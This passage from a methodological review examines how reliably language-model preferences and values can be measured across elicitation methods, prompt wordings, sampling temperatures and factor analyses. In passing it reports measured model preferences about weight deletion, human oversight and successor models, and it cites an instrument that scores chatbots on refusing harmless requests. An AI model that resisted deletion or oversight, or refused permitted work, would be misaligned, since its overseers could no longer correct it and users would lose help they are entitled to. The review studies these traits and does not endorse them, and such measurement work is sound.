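The 38-method projection treats the five methods as independent draws from a larger set, which they clearly are not. Averaged over the language models, the outcome scores from forced choice and self-prediction correlate at 0.99, those from the two ramps at 0.86, and those from forced choice and the numeric ramp at 0.01. The study therefore has closer to three distinct methods than five.

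This makes the result worse. The language model × outcome component is the average covariance over the ten pairs of methods, and two of those pairs consist of similar methods. If language-model-specific preferences correlated at 0.62 within these two pairs and not at all in the other eight, the component would equal the 0.0279 that Hung found. In that case, adding new kinds of method would never reach 0.80, because the language-model-specific preferences measured by different kinds would be uncorrelated. We cannot rule this out from Hung's components.

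Hung predicted that all ten correlations between methods would be positive, because he scored every method so that a higher number means greater willingness to accept the outcome. Two are negative, and both involve the verbal ramp, which correlates −0.29 with forced choice. He concedes that part of this ramp could be reversed, since he had to write the wording for pleasant outcomes himself. An error in those outcomes alone is possible, but a complete reversal is implausible because correcting it would change the correlation between the two ramps from 0.86 to −0.86.

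The wording of the verbal ramp may also have caused problems. Keeling and colleagues found that one language model, Command R+, gave up points to avoid intense pain but took them again when the pain was "excruciating". According to Mikaelson and colleagues, some language models in that study also treated "extremely mild" as severe. A single switching level cannot describe such answers. But even without the verbal ramp, at least 81% of the language-model-specific preference changes with the method, so neither problem can explain the main result.

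Wording is harder to rule out. Hung used one wording for each outcome under each method, so the 18.6% for the three-way interaction includes reactions to the phrasing. In the invented example, the same design would merge the three-way component of 0.15 with the wording component of 0.12, and the share that seems to change with the method would rise from 37% to 52%. Some of Hung's 87.6% may therefore be due to phrasing that another researcher could have changed while keeping the same method.

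The study is a preprint by one author, who collected the data in 102 minutes during a research sprint. He recorded his predictions and analysis rules beforehand, though only in his own repository. Nobody seems to have published a replication or a reply yet.

### Single outcomes

Hung also calculated a separate coefficient for each outcome, which measures how consistently the methods rank the language models on it. Human oversight has the highest, at 0.894, followed by criticism at 0.769 and the properties of a successor at 0.746. The coefficient is zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation, and memory across conversations. Hung points out that several of these four outcomes matter for policy. Anthropic, for example, has promised to preserve the weights of retired language models and lets some of its models end distressing conversations.

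The language models' scores differed more on weight deletion than on any other outcome, but each method ranked the models differently. A coefficient of zero therefore does not mean that the models are indifferent or that they all agree.

Each coefficient is estimated from only five language models, so the differences between outcomes are weaker evidence than they look. If every outcome had a true coefficient of 0.35, more than a third of the estimates would be zero, so it isn't surprising that four of the 15 are. Under the same assumption, an estimate as high as the one for human oversight would appear among the 15 only about one time in twenty. The 95% interval for human oversight is still wide, from roughly 0.6 to 0.99. It's reasonable to think that the methods agree about human oversight, but not to conclude that they fail to agree about weight deletion in particular.

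### Changing the context instead of the method

Hung did not vary the deployment context, the task a language model is doing when it makes a choice. He suggests that context changes preferences about as much as the elicitation method does, citing *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's two main experiments, five language models chose between pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no context.

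Their results do not support such a close comparison. The rankings of 50 outcomes in different contexts correlated at 0.96 on average, whereas two of Hung's methods could produce unrelated rankings. The correlation of 0.96 is partly due to the choice of outcomes, which range from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, so almost any sensible respondent would put many of them in the same order. But even among outcomes about saving human lives in different regions, the average correlation was 0.88.

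Trade-offs between outcomes were less stable. Trhlik and colleagues calculated how many units of one outcome are worth one unit of another in each of the five contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest. Hung cites this figure. It compares the two most extreme contexts, and some of the gap would appear by chance even if context had no effect. The typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55.

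In a separate experiment, the language models compared countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. For Llama 3.3, changing the context shifted the choices significantly in 37% of the tests. Paraphrasing did so in 10% (three tests out of 30), and changing the temperature did so in 5%, which is about what chance would produce. These percentages depend on how much data each test used, so they are not shares of variance, but context clearly mattered more than paraphrasing or temperature.

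Context can also change how language models rank against each other. Trhlik and colleagues had nine language models write free text in five contexts and scored it for emotions and personality traits. The rankings agreed only moderately across contexts, with an average correlation a little under 0.6. But the models' scores were so close together that tiny changes were enough to reorder the models.

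### Evidence on values

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to crossing elicitation methods on Schwartz's values. Given 5,144 situations, such as everyday moral dilemmas, language models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs, and wrote their own. A scoring program then identified which of the ten values each response supported.

| Methods compared | Median rank correlation |
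|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free text | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free text | 0.43 |

Each correlation is calculated across ten values within one of 17 language models with fixed settings, so it includes any ranking of the values that the models share. The comparable figure from Hung's components, leaving out the residual, is 0.2162 / 0.7249 = 0.30. The correlations here are higher, perhaps because the ratings and choices concerned the same written responses to the same situations. When Chetvergov and colleagues compared free text with Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire, which uses different material, the correlation was 0.037.

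Some of the disagreement with free text may come from the scoring. The main scoring program found no values in almost half of the written responses, which Chetvergov and colleagues considered too many to make a firm claim about whether the profiles match. In their comparison of ratings with choices, which does not need the program, the typical language model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

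Agreement can also depend on details within a method. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared the stated value preferences of 24 language models with the values behind their choices in dilemmas. For one version of Llama 3.1, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions. When the dilemmas also included these options, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. The study excluded neutral answers from the rankings, so there was often little left to rank in this last condition. This may be one reason the wider literature is inconsistent. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which cultural effects grew stronger without fixed answer options and another in which answers were fairly consistent with and without them.

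Very different methods sometimes agree reasonably well. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025), Claude models explored a virtual building whose rooms held messages on topics they had said they liked, coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism. The models' choices generally matched their stated preferences, though more closely for some models than for others. This is consistent with Hung's results, because options such as a favourite topic and criticism differed widely in appeal, and because the experiment tested each model's own order of preference, for which Hung's data also give the higher coefficient.

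Methods can disagree about the size of a preference as well as the order of preferences. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) avoids the problem of units by measuring preferences in money. When asked for the highest tax it would accept in nine scenarios, Claude Haiku gave median answers between $575 and $1,650 a year. When asked to vote on a tax of $3,000, it voted yes every time, even though the question assumed a lower income. Its answers to the open-ended question were also 2.8 times as high when it could reason before naming a figure.

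## How much of the variance comes from wording and from repeated sampling?

Hung asked about each outcome in only one wording per method, so some of the differences he found between methods may come from the wording. To measure the effect of wording, a researcher needs several wordings under each method and several answers to each wording.

### Separating wording from chance

As in the invented example, the variance among answers to the same prompt estimates the sampling component, and the variance between wordings, minus the part due to chance, estimates the wording component.

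With only one answer per wording, the estimated variance from wording also includes sampling noise. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how much changes to a test question affect language models' results, therefore treats its estimate of the variance from prompts as an upper bound.

Sampling many answers to one wording shows only how much the answers vary between samples. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) describes an extreme case, a pilot in which a language model graded 20 responses twice and gave identical scores both times. The reliability coefficient was 1.000, but a model that made the same mistakes every time would also get 1.000. A different wording of the grading instructions might still have changed the scores.

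The repeated answers also have to come from the same version of the model. Companies sometimes update a language model without announcing it, and *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a paper on audits of brand recommendations, warns that these updates can look like noise.

In *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2025) paraphrased each question and sampled repeated answers to each paraphrase, although their 15 questions asked for everyday estimates, not about values. One asked how many trucks someone needs to move 150, 500 or 1,000 boxes. They made the paraphrases by translating each question through two other languages and back into English, then kept the 50 that differed most. Five language models each answered every paraphrase 50 times with every input value, so each model gave 7,500 answers per question.

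Wording accounted for between 0.3% and 37.9% of the variance, depending on the question and the language model, with a median of about 5%. Sampling accounted for between 4.8% and 96.1%, with a median of 80%. The rest came from the input values, such as the number of boxes. At the medians, sampling contributes about 16 times as much variance to a single answer as wording does. Averaging 16 answers to the same prompt would reduce the sampling variance to 5% of the original total, about the same as the wording variance. With more answers, wording would contribute more than sampling.

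These sampling shares include more than random draws from stable opinions, because the questions left room for different assumptions and a second language model had to extract a number from each free-text answer. For a question about how many kilograms someone would lose or gain on a diet in a month, Gemma 12B's answers had a variance of about 30 million, or a standard deviation of roughly 5,500 kilograms. A few absurd or misread numbers must have produced most of that variance.

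A very low figure for repetition can be misleading too. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variance in reasoning tests to repeated runs and leaves about a quarter unexplained. But the 1% seems to measure how much overall scores differ between runs. Random variation in the answers to individual questions mostly cancels out over a run, so it would be counted in the unexplained quarter.

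### A noise-to-signal ratio for survey answers

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how answers about values vary with wording and with repeated sampling. They gave 12 language models ten questions from the Integrated Values Survey, which merges two large international surveys. The questions cover subjects such as happiness, national pride, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. Researchers use answers to these ten questions to place countries on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which has one axis from survival to self-expression values and another from traditional to secular-rational values.

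Nguyen and Ahmad left the questions unchanged and varied the system prompt, which is the instruction that comes before a question. They used 30 versions, combining three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". To measure sampling noise, they ran one neutral version with ten different seeds. A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, so the same seed should reproduce the same draws. They then calculated, for each language model and question:

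noise-to-signal ratio = (standard deviation across seeds + standard deviation across prompts) / standard deviation of the language models' average answers

Refusals removed 3 of the 120 pairs of language model and question. Among the remaining 117, the median ratio was 0.87, and the ratio exceeded 1 in 49 pairs (42%). Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the cultural map, a distance comparable to that between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11 units.

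The tone result is a good reason to distrust a position based on one prompt. The ratio is harder to interpret, because it isn't a share of variance. It uses the sum of two standard deviations, which overstates the combined noise when the two sources are independent. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge this and call their sum a conservative upper bound. If you instead take the square root of the summed variances, about 37 pairs exceed 1, based on their rounded published figures.

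Some invented numbers show how much information the ratio loses. Reliability here is the share of variance that comes from stable differences between language models:

| Language models | Wording | Sampling | Ratio | Reliability, one answer | Ten answers to one wording | One answer to each of ten wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
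| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

The first three columns are variances, and the last row is the running example with the method fixed. A ratio of exactly 1 can correspond to a reliability of 0.50 or 0.67. Researchers also can't tell from the ratio whether repeating the prompt will help, as it does in the second row but not in the first. The ratio describes a single answer, but each position on the map is an average over ten prompts. A question with a ratio above 1 can therefore still give a reliable average, so Nguyen and Ahmad's advice to exclude such questions seems too strict.

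The "signal" in the denominator also contains some noise, because each language model's average is uncertain. This matters little for a language model that answered all 30 prompts. But AceGPT-7B gave only nine usable answers about abortion, with a standard deviation of 3.97 on a ten-point scale. The standard error of its average is about 1.3, nearly as large as the 1.46 counted as signal for that question. Noise in the denominator makes the ratio too low, while adding standard deviations makes it too high.

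A language model can also have a low ratio even when its answers are unstable. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 25 of the 29 other prompts. Its ratio was still only 0.57, because the language models differed so much from one another on that question.

### Temperature and seeds

Nguyen and Ahmad measured noise from wording and noise from repeated sampling at different temperatures. For the nine language models they ran on their own computers, they varied the wording at temperature 0 and the seed at temperature 1.

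The same difference in probability between two wordings can account for very different shares of the variance at different sampling temperatures. Suppose that at temperature 1 a language model answers yes 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the wording variance is 0.01 and the sampling variance is 0.24, so wording accounts for 4% of the total. At temperature zero, the model always gives the likelier answer, which is yes to the first wording and no to the second. The wording variance is then 0.25 and the sampling variance is zero, so wording accounts for all of the variance.

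The ratio would combine a wording standard deviation of 0.50 from temperature zero with a sampling standard deviation of 0.49 from temperature 1, so it would count the language model's near-even split between yes and no twice. Temperature zero can also hide an effect of wording. If the second wording raised the probability of yes from 60% to 90%, the model would still output yes for both wordings.

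Nguyen and Ahmad ran the GPT models at the default temperature throughout, with one answer per prompt version. The variation across prompts therefore already includes sampling noise, and the ratio adds that noise again. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, has a standard deviation across seeds of zero on all ten questions, because Anthropic's interface has no seed setting and they ran the model deterministically. They rightly call its ratios lower bounds. However, researchers can measure sampling noise without a seed by sending the same prompt several times at a temperature above zero.

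With these reservations, their figures can be converted into rough shares of variance. For happiness, averaging the squared standard deviations over the 12 language models gives about 58% for differences between language models, 28% for sampling and 14% for wording. For abortion, the shares are 31%, 34% and 35%. But AceGPT alone accounts for more than 60% of the noise on the abortion question, so the abortion shares don't describe a typical language model well.

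Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested directly whether the choice between greedy decoding (the equivalent of temperature zero) and sampling changes a study's conclusions. He gave four language models 143 prompts based on the World Values Survey. They either answered with a number alone or reasoned step by step before answering. He then compared the answers with those of people in six countries. The table shows the mean squared difference from people in the United States, with every answer scale converted to run from 0 to 1:

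| Language model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Step by step, greedy | Step by step, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

For comparison, the difference was 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. With step-by-step reasoning and sampling, Mistral is about as close to Americans as the British are. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding puts it much further from Americans than Germany is from Iran.

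Sampling brought the answers closer to the American ones in all eight comparisons. Libovický concludes that greedy decoding underestimates how well language models agree with people. But part of the difference may be arithmetic, because averages of many samples, like averages of human populations, tend to lie nearer the middle of a scale than single answers do. For example, if a language model says yes 60% of the time and the human average is 0.5, the squared difference is 0.01 for the average of many samples and 0.25 for the greedy answer.

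The effect of reasoning also depended on decoding. For Mistral, reasoning halved the difference under sampling and doubled it under greedy decoding. A study that used only one kind of decoding would have found only one of these results and reported it as the effect of reasoning.

Libovický needed about 100 samples before the mean squared difference settled to within 0.005 of its final value, and several hundred for a measure that compares whole distributions of answers. Most of the earlier studies he reviewed used between one and ten samples. Each of his samples was a complete questionnaire answered in a single conversation, so an unusual early answer could influence the later ones. Because errors on questions within a conversation are not independent, each whole conversation counts as one sample.

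### Which wordings does the estimate cover?

Estimates of the wording share differ partly because studies sample wordings from different populations, where a population is the set of prompts that a researcher would accept as substitutes for one another. The wording component applies only to the population sampled.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires wording variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring. By this rule, asking for step-by-step reasoning is a new elicitation method, not a new wording. The combative tone in Nguyen and Ahmad's prompts is a borderline case, because one version told the language model to answer "directly and decisively", which could discourage answers in the middle of a scale.

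Nguyen and Ahmad's 30 prompts also don't measure the effect of rewording the questions themselves. In an earlier run, they asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, partly because AceGPT had refused the original question. The median ratio for that question was 1.45 with "the role of God" and 0.95 with the original wording, and the largest ratios were 7.31 and 3.16, respectively.

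Kunievsky and Evans, by contrast, chose the 50 most different paraphrases out of 500, so wording probably accounts for a larger share of the variance in their results than it would with a random selection.

Shen and colleagues changed the order and labels of the options in their 206 survey questions, and also used three prompt styles: a plain instruction, one that started the language model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and one that included an unrelated example question. Language models whose answers changed a lot between prompt styles also tended to change their answers a lot when the options were reordered or relabeled, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.93 depending on how the researchers extracted the answer. Larger language models were more stable. Scoring by the probability of the whole option text was the most stable method overall, but stability alone is weak evidence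 that a method is good because, as Shen and colleagues point out, a method that always gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but uninformative.

One of their measures, the mismatch rate, is how often the preferred option changes between two versions of a prompt. When they scored written answers, they took the most frequent choice in ten samples at temperature 1, so some mismatches are due to chance. If a model chooses one of two options 60% of the time, the majority choice in ten samples will differ between two runs of the same prompt about 39% of the time, with ties broken at random. A mismatch rate for written answers is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for two runs of the same prompt. The methods that read probabilities directly do not have this problem but also gave considerable mismatch rates, so wording has some effect.

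Scoring details can matter more than wording. In some language models, such as Bloomz, the letter A with a space before it is a different token from the letter A alone. Reading the probability of one instead of the other could change more than half of the answers.

The wording share also depends on what the researcher scores and on what else varies in the study. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts explained 36% of the variance in originality but only 4% of the variance in how much the language models produced. Chance variation within a language model explained 11% of the variance in originality and 34% in quantity. If Kunievsky and Evans had asked about 150, 160 and 170 boxes, the input values would have produced less variance, so the wording share would have been larger even if the wordings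 had the same effects. Hung's 31.1% for differences between repetitions is not comparable with any of these shares, because each of his scores already combines several answers.

### Shifting all language models or reordering them

A standard deviation calculated separately for each language model, like the one in Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio, can be the same whether a change of wording shifts every model's score equally or changes the models' order. Suppose three models score 3, 4 and 5 on security under one wording, 4, 5 and 6 under a second, and 4, 3 and 6 under a third. The second and third wordings each move every score one point from the first, so each model's standard deviation is the same whichever of the two is compared with the first. But only the third wording changes the order, by putting the second model below the first.

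Wording changes that shift all models' scores equally count as error in an absolute coefficient but not in a relative one. If the estimate of the wording component includes these shifts, rankings look less reliable than they are.

Nguyen and Ahmad's results contain both a shared shift and a reordering of the language models. On average, the friendly and combative tones both moved the models towards self-expression and secular-rational values on the map. The combative tone raised the average position on the secular-rational axis by 0.51 units. But the tones did not move all the models equally, as Mistral's 2.41 and Qwen2.5-3B's 0.11 show. Because every model received the same 30 prompts, an analysis of variance could separate the two effects.

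*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) makes this separation for a different factor, the company that provides the language model. Several language models scored the same texts on qualities such as integrity. Systematic differences between providers made up 33.4% of the variance, and would cancel when comparing texts scored by one provider. Another 32.2% came from providers scoring particular texts differently, but this figure includes sampling noise because the variance model had no repeated answers.

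The shared shift is much harder to estimate than the reordering. With 12 language models and 30 wordings, the reordering has 11 × 29 = 319 degrees of freedom, but the shared shift has only 29, and adding language models does not increase that number. In Zhu's simulations, a language model graded 210 responses under only three wordings of its instructions, with no sampling noise. The estimates of the shared shift's variance averaged the true value of 0.175, but their standard deviation was 0.183. A single study of this size could easily estimate the variance as zero or as twice its true value.

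## What have factor analyses of language model answers found?

Factor analysis shows which scores rise and fall together, whereas repeated samples and wordings show how steady a score is. Factor analyses of language models' questionnaire answers have produced results that look contradictory: some studies find five clear factors, others one dominant component or no sensible structure. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies treated as a respondent.

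### What counts as a respondent

A factor analysis starts from a table with one row per respondent, and its correlations describe how scores vary together from row to row. In a study of people, each row is a person. In a study of language models, a row can be at least three things:

| One row is | What differs between rows | Why two scores might correlate |
|---|---|---|
| A language model | Training | Training for caution may raise several scores at once |
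| A run of one language model | Chance in sampling | Early answers in a conversation influence later ones |
| A persona given to a language model | The description in the prompt | The model has learned which traits tend to go together in people |

The same language model can contribute to different correlations between two values, depending on whether they are computed across models, runs or personas. Suppose that model A averages 5 on both benevolence and achievement and model B averages 3 on both, so the two values correlate positively across models. If A answers every question in a new conversation, its answers vary independently around 5, and the correlation across runs is zero. If a researcher then asks A to play nurses and stock traders, and A makes the nurses kind and unambitious and the traders the opposite, the two values will correlate negatively across personas.

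### Five factors across 25 language models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* analyzes a data table whose rows are language models. Earlier studies used personality tests written for people, so a poor result could simply mean that human traits do not describe language models well. This study uses 240 new statements about habits typical of chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five language models from 17 developers rated, on a five-point scale, how well each statement described them. They did this 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

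An exploratory analysis gave five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The number was partly a judgement, because a standard comparison with random data suggested 19 factors, most of them small. Five was chosen after comparing solutions with five to nine factors. The resulting scales use 100 of the 240 statements and have internal consistencies between 0.93 and 0.97.

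The study considers the factors replicable because they look the same in runs 1–15 and runs 16–30. It measures this with Tucker's congruence coefficient, which compares a factor's loadings in one analysis (x) with its loadings in another (y):

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

A value of 1 means the two sets of loadings are proportional, and researchers usually treat factors with values above 0.95 as equivalent. The five factors scored between 0.957 and 0.976.

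This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both halves contain the same 25 language models. The models' scores on each of the five scales correlated at 0.965 or higher between the halves, so the factors could not have changed much. Leaving out one developer's models at a time is a better test. Most omissions made little difference, but without OpenAI's four models the congruence for verbosity dropped to 0.61.

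The factor structure has to come from differences among the 25 models, because the 30 runs do not enlarge the sample. Each statement had its own conversation, so a model's seventh answer to one statement has no connection with its seventh answer to another, and extra runs cannot create correlations between statements. Averaging the runs before the analysis left the factors almost unchanged, with a congruence of at least 0.99.

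A confirmatory model with five factors, in which each statement loads on only one factor, has a CFI of 0.528 and an RMSEA of 0.079. By Kenny's conventions, the CFI is very poor but the RMSEA is only mediocre. The RMSEA looks better because most pairs of statements barely correlate. The published figures imply that a null model with no correlations would have an RMSEA of only about 0.11, so hardly any factor model could score very badly on that index. The CFI shows that the five factors remove only about half of the null model's misfit. Letting statements load on several factors raises the CFI to 0.646, and keeping just six statements per factor raises it to 0.813.

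### Reliable scores that disagree across formats

The same 25 models also answered 60 scenario items, each of which describes a situation and offers four replies to choose from. The items covered the same 12 topics as the statements, including hedging and agreeing with users to please them. Across the models, scores from the two formats had an average correlation of −0.067. A positive correlation would be expected if models that describe themselves as frequent hedgers also picked the hedged replies, and likewise for the other topics.

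So the scores fail Campbell and Fiske's first criterion, convergent validity. The equivalent number in the invented matrix is 0.41. The scenario scores may be unreliable, since each topic has only five scenario items, but this is unlikely to explain the whole failure. Even if their reliability were only 0.3, a true correlation of 0.6 would still appear as about 0.3. The problem can't be detected from the high internal consistency of the rating scales, because all the statements share one format.

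Some of that consistency may come from the format. The models also took an established questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, and its extraversion scale had an internal consistency of only 0.17. Using only the items where agreement means extraversion raised this to 0.93, probably because some language models agree more than others with any statement, whether it describes a talkative person or a quiet one. This tendency makes items worded in the same direction correlate and lowers the consistency of a balanced scale. Nearly all items on the boldness and verbosity scales are worded in the same direction, so the tendency may explain part of their consistency.

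The study then compared the models' self-descriptions with their behaviour. The models replied to 20 everyday prompts. Three language models acting as judges rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of them.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
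| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

The models' self-reports correlated 0.09 on average with people's ratings, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings cannot explain such a low correlation, because ratings this reliable would still allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness, where people and judges largely agreed about which models are guarded, but the models' self-reports matched neither. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

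Verbosity may be an exception, though the interval for its correlation of 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also correlated only 0.12 with reply length in words. The study measured all this behaviour with 20 prompts, and a broader set might show more agreement.

For responsiveness, self-reports oddly correlate more strongly with the judges' ratings than with people's. A single factor behind all three measures could not easily produce this pattern. If self-report, judges and people have loadings a, b and c on that factor, the correlations are ab between self-report and judges, bc between judges and people, and ac between self-report and people. The product of the first two is ac × b², which cannot exceed ac because b² is at most 1. The correlation between self-report and people should therefore be at least 0.53 × 0.59 = 0.31, but it is 0.18.

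With 25 models, this shortfall could be due to chance. If it is real, language models share something as respondents and as judges that people do not. A researcher who uses a language model to score free text would then have two overlapping methods, and the CT-CU model would attribute the overlap to the values.

### One component across 45 questionnaires

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) found a much simpler structure. They gave 50 language models 45 questionnaires on topics such as personality, emotion, values and well-being, and reduced each questionnaire to one score per model. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. Unlike a factor model, it does not separate out the variance unique to each score.

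The first component captured 47.1% of the variance, compared with about 8% expected by chance if the 45 scores were unrelated. If every pair of scores were equally correlated, ignoring sign, 47.1% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.46. Questionnaires about mindfulness and wanting definite answers seem to measure different things, yet scores on both correlated above 0.9 with the component.

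However, the 47.1% is for the summary scores, and the way Plisiecki and colleagues made these scores favours a general component. They based each score on the leading dimension within its questionnaire. If a general way of answering is the largest influence on responses to many questionnaires, the scores will keep it and drop most of the rest. In the questionnaire on Schwartz's values, the leading dimension explained only about 20% of the variance in the items, so the main analysis probably left out much of what distinguishes security from achievement.

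Three psychology students rated about 300 items on six properties to find out what the component means. Items about inner life correlated more positively with the component, with a standardised coefficient of 0.23 holding the other properties constant. Socially desirable items correlated more negatively, with a coefficient of −0.41. Language models that score high on the component therefore tend to claim feelings more readily and virtues less readily. The six properties together explained only 22% of the variation in these correlations between items.

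Reversed response scales may have weakened this result. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales on reactions to reward and threat. One of them is "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit", which a model that claims feelings should agree with. But the standard form runs from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for "very false for me", so a negative correlation would mean agreement. If Plisiecki and colleagues kept that numbering, which seems likely, these items count against the inner-life explanation when they should count in its favour. The 47.1% would not change, because it does not depend on scale direction.

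### Method factor or real disposition?

Some evidence suggests that the component may be a method factor, meaning a reaction to questionnaires written for people. When Plisiecki and colleagues asked the models to answer as a typical person would, the variance between models fell by about 61% for a typical item. A score built from the items on which disagreement shrank most correlated 0.86 with the component.

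Answers to one of the Schwartz items, "I seek out pleasure in life", varied almost 16 times as much between models under the neutral prompt as when the models simulated a person. A low score on such an item may mean that a model treats the statement as inapplicable to software rather than that it gives pleasure a low priority.

But the component could also be a real disposition. A company that trains its model not to claim feelings probably wants it to behave that way in conversation too. If the training works, the questionnaires measure something that users would notice, although much narrower than the dozens of traits they were designed to measure.

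Another prompt asked the models to answer as themselves, using whatever in them corresponds to human experience. The leading component still captured 41.3% of the variance, but the models' rankings on the score built from the shrinking items correlated only 0.48 with their rankings under the neutral prompt. A stable disposition should produce more similar rankings under different instructions, so this is some evidence for a method effect.

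All 45 questionnaires ask for a number in response to a printed item, so the design cannot show whether the answers correlate because of the rating scale or because the values themselves are related. The invented matrix has the same limitation if you keep only its rating-scale scores. The three values then correlate at 0.358, and the first component captures (1 + 2 × 0.358)/3 = 57% of the variance. That percentage is the same whether the rating scale produces the whole correlation or has no effect. Distinguishing these explanations requires a second method, such as forced choices between equally desirable statements, or a count of how often each model claims feelings in ordinary conversation.

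*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* found no component of this size. Its largest factor explained only 8% of the variance, though the two percentages are not directly comparable because single statements contain more noise than summary scores. The wording of the items may also explain the difference. They describe habits, avoid words such as "feel" and "enjoy", and are written to reduce the pressure to give a flattering answer, which removes much of what seems to drive the component.

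### Runs of one language model

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, treated repeated runs of the same model as the rows of their data. They gave the HEXACO-60, a 60-item questionnaire on six personality traits, to 365 people and about 400 times each to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. A second questionnaire covered "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty. These models are now old, but the problem with the design applies to newer models too.

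The confirmatory factor model had a CFI of 0.75 for the human respondents, so a low CFI alone does not distinguish language models from people. The same model gave correlations between factors above 1 for GPT-3.5, and the software never reached a solution for GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, so factor analysis was impossible. One likely cause of these failures is that traits hardly vary between runs of one language model.

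In an exploratory analysis, the first factor for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, where agreement counts against the trait. These items come from different traits and share only the direction of their wording, so this looks like a method factor.

Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires do not measure the same traits in language models as in people, and suggest that language models may not have such traits. Runs of a single model are poor evidence for that suggestion. If one person filled in the HEXACO-60 400 times in an afternoon, the answers would vary with mood and carelessness, and nobody would expect six personality traits to emerge from that variation. Similarly, GPT-4 could be much more honest than GPT-3.5 even if its honesty never varied from run to run.

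Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes a language model is like a population of people. They argue that even if it is more like one individual, honesty should still correlate negatively with the dark traits, as it does in people (−0.33 to −0.57). But a correlation between people need not hold within one person. In GPT-3.5, honesty correlated positively with all four dark traits, at 0.40 or 0.41, which looks more like a single influence on the whole questionnaire than four separate relationships.

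Putting all the items in the same prompt may have influenced the results, since an unusual early answer could affect later ones. The temperature also varied between runs, but the exploratory analysis found no sensible structure at any of ten fixed temperatures either.

Average scores can hide these problems, as the results for GPT-4 show. Its honesty scores correlated negatively with the four dark traits (−0.22 to −0.24), as expected. A researcher who looked only at these correlations might have taken them as evidence of validity.

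### Personas

Persona prompts make the respondents different, so there is more variance to analyse. In *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, Serapio-García and colleagues (2025) gave two established personality questionnaires to simulated respondents, collecting more than half a million answers from 18 language models. For the largest models trained to follow instructions, the correlations for convergent validity were about 0.80 to 0.90, according to the summary in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Describing a personality in the prompt also changed the text the models then wrote.

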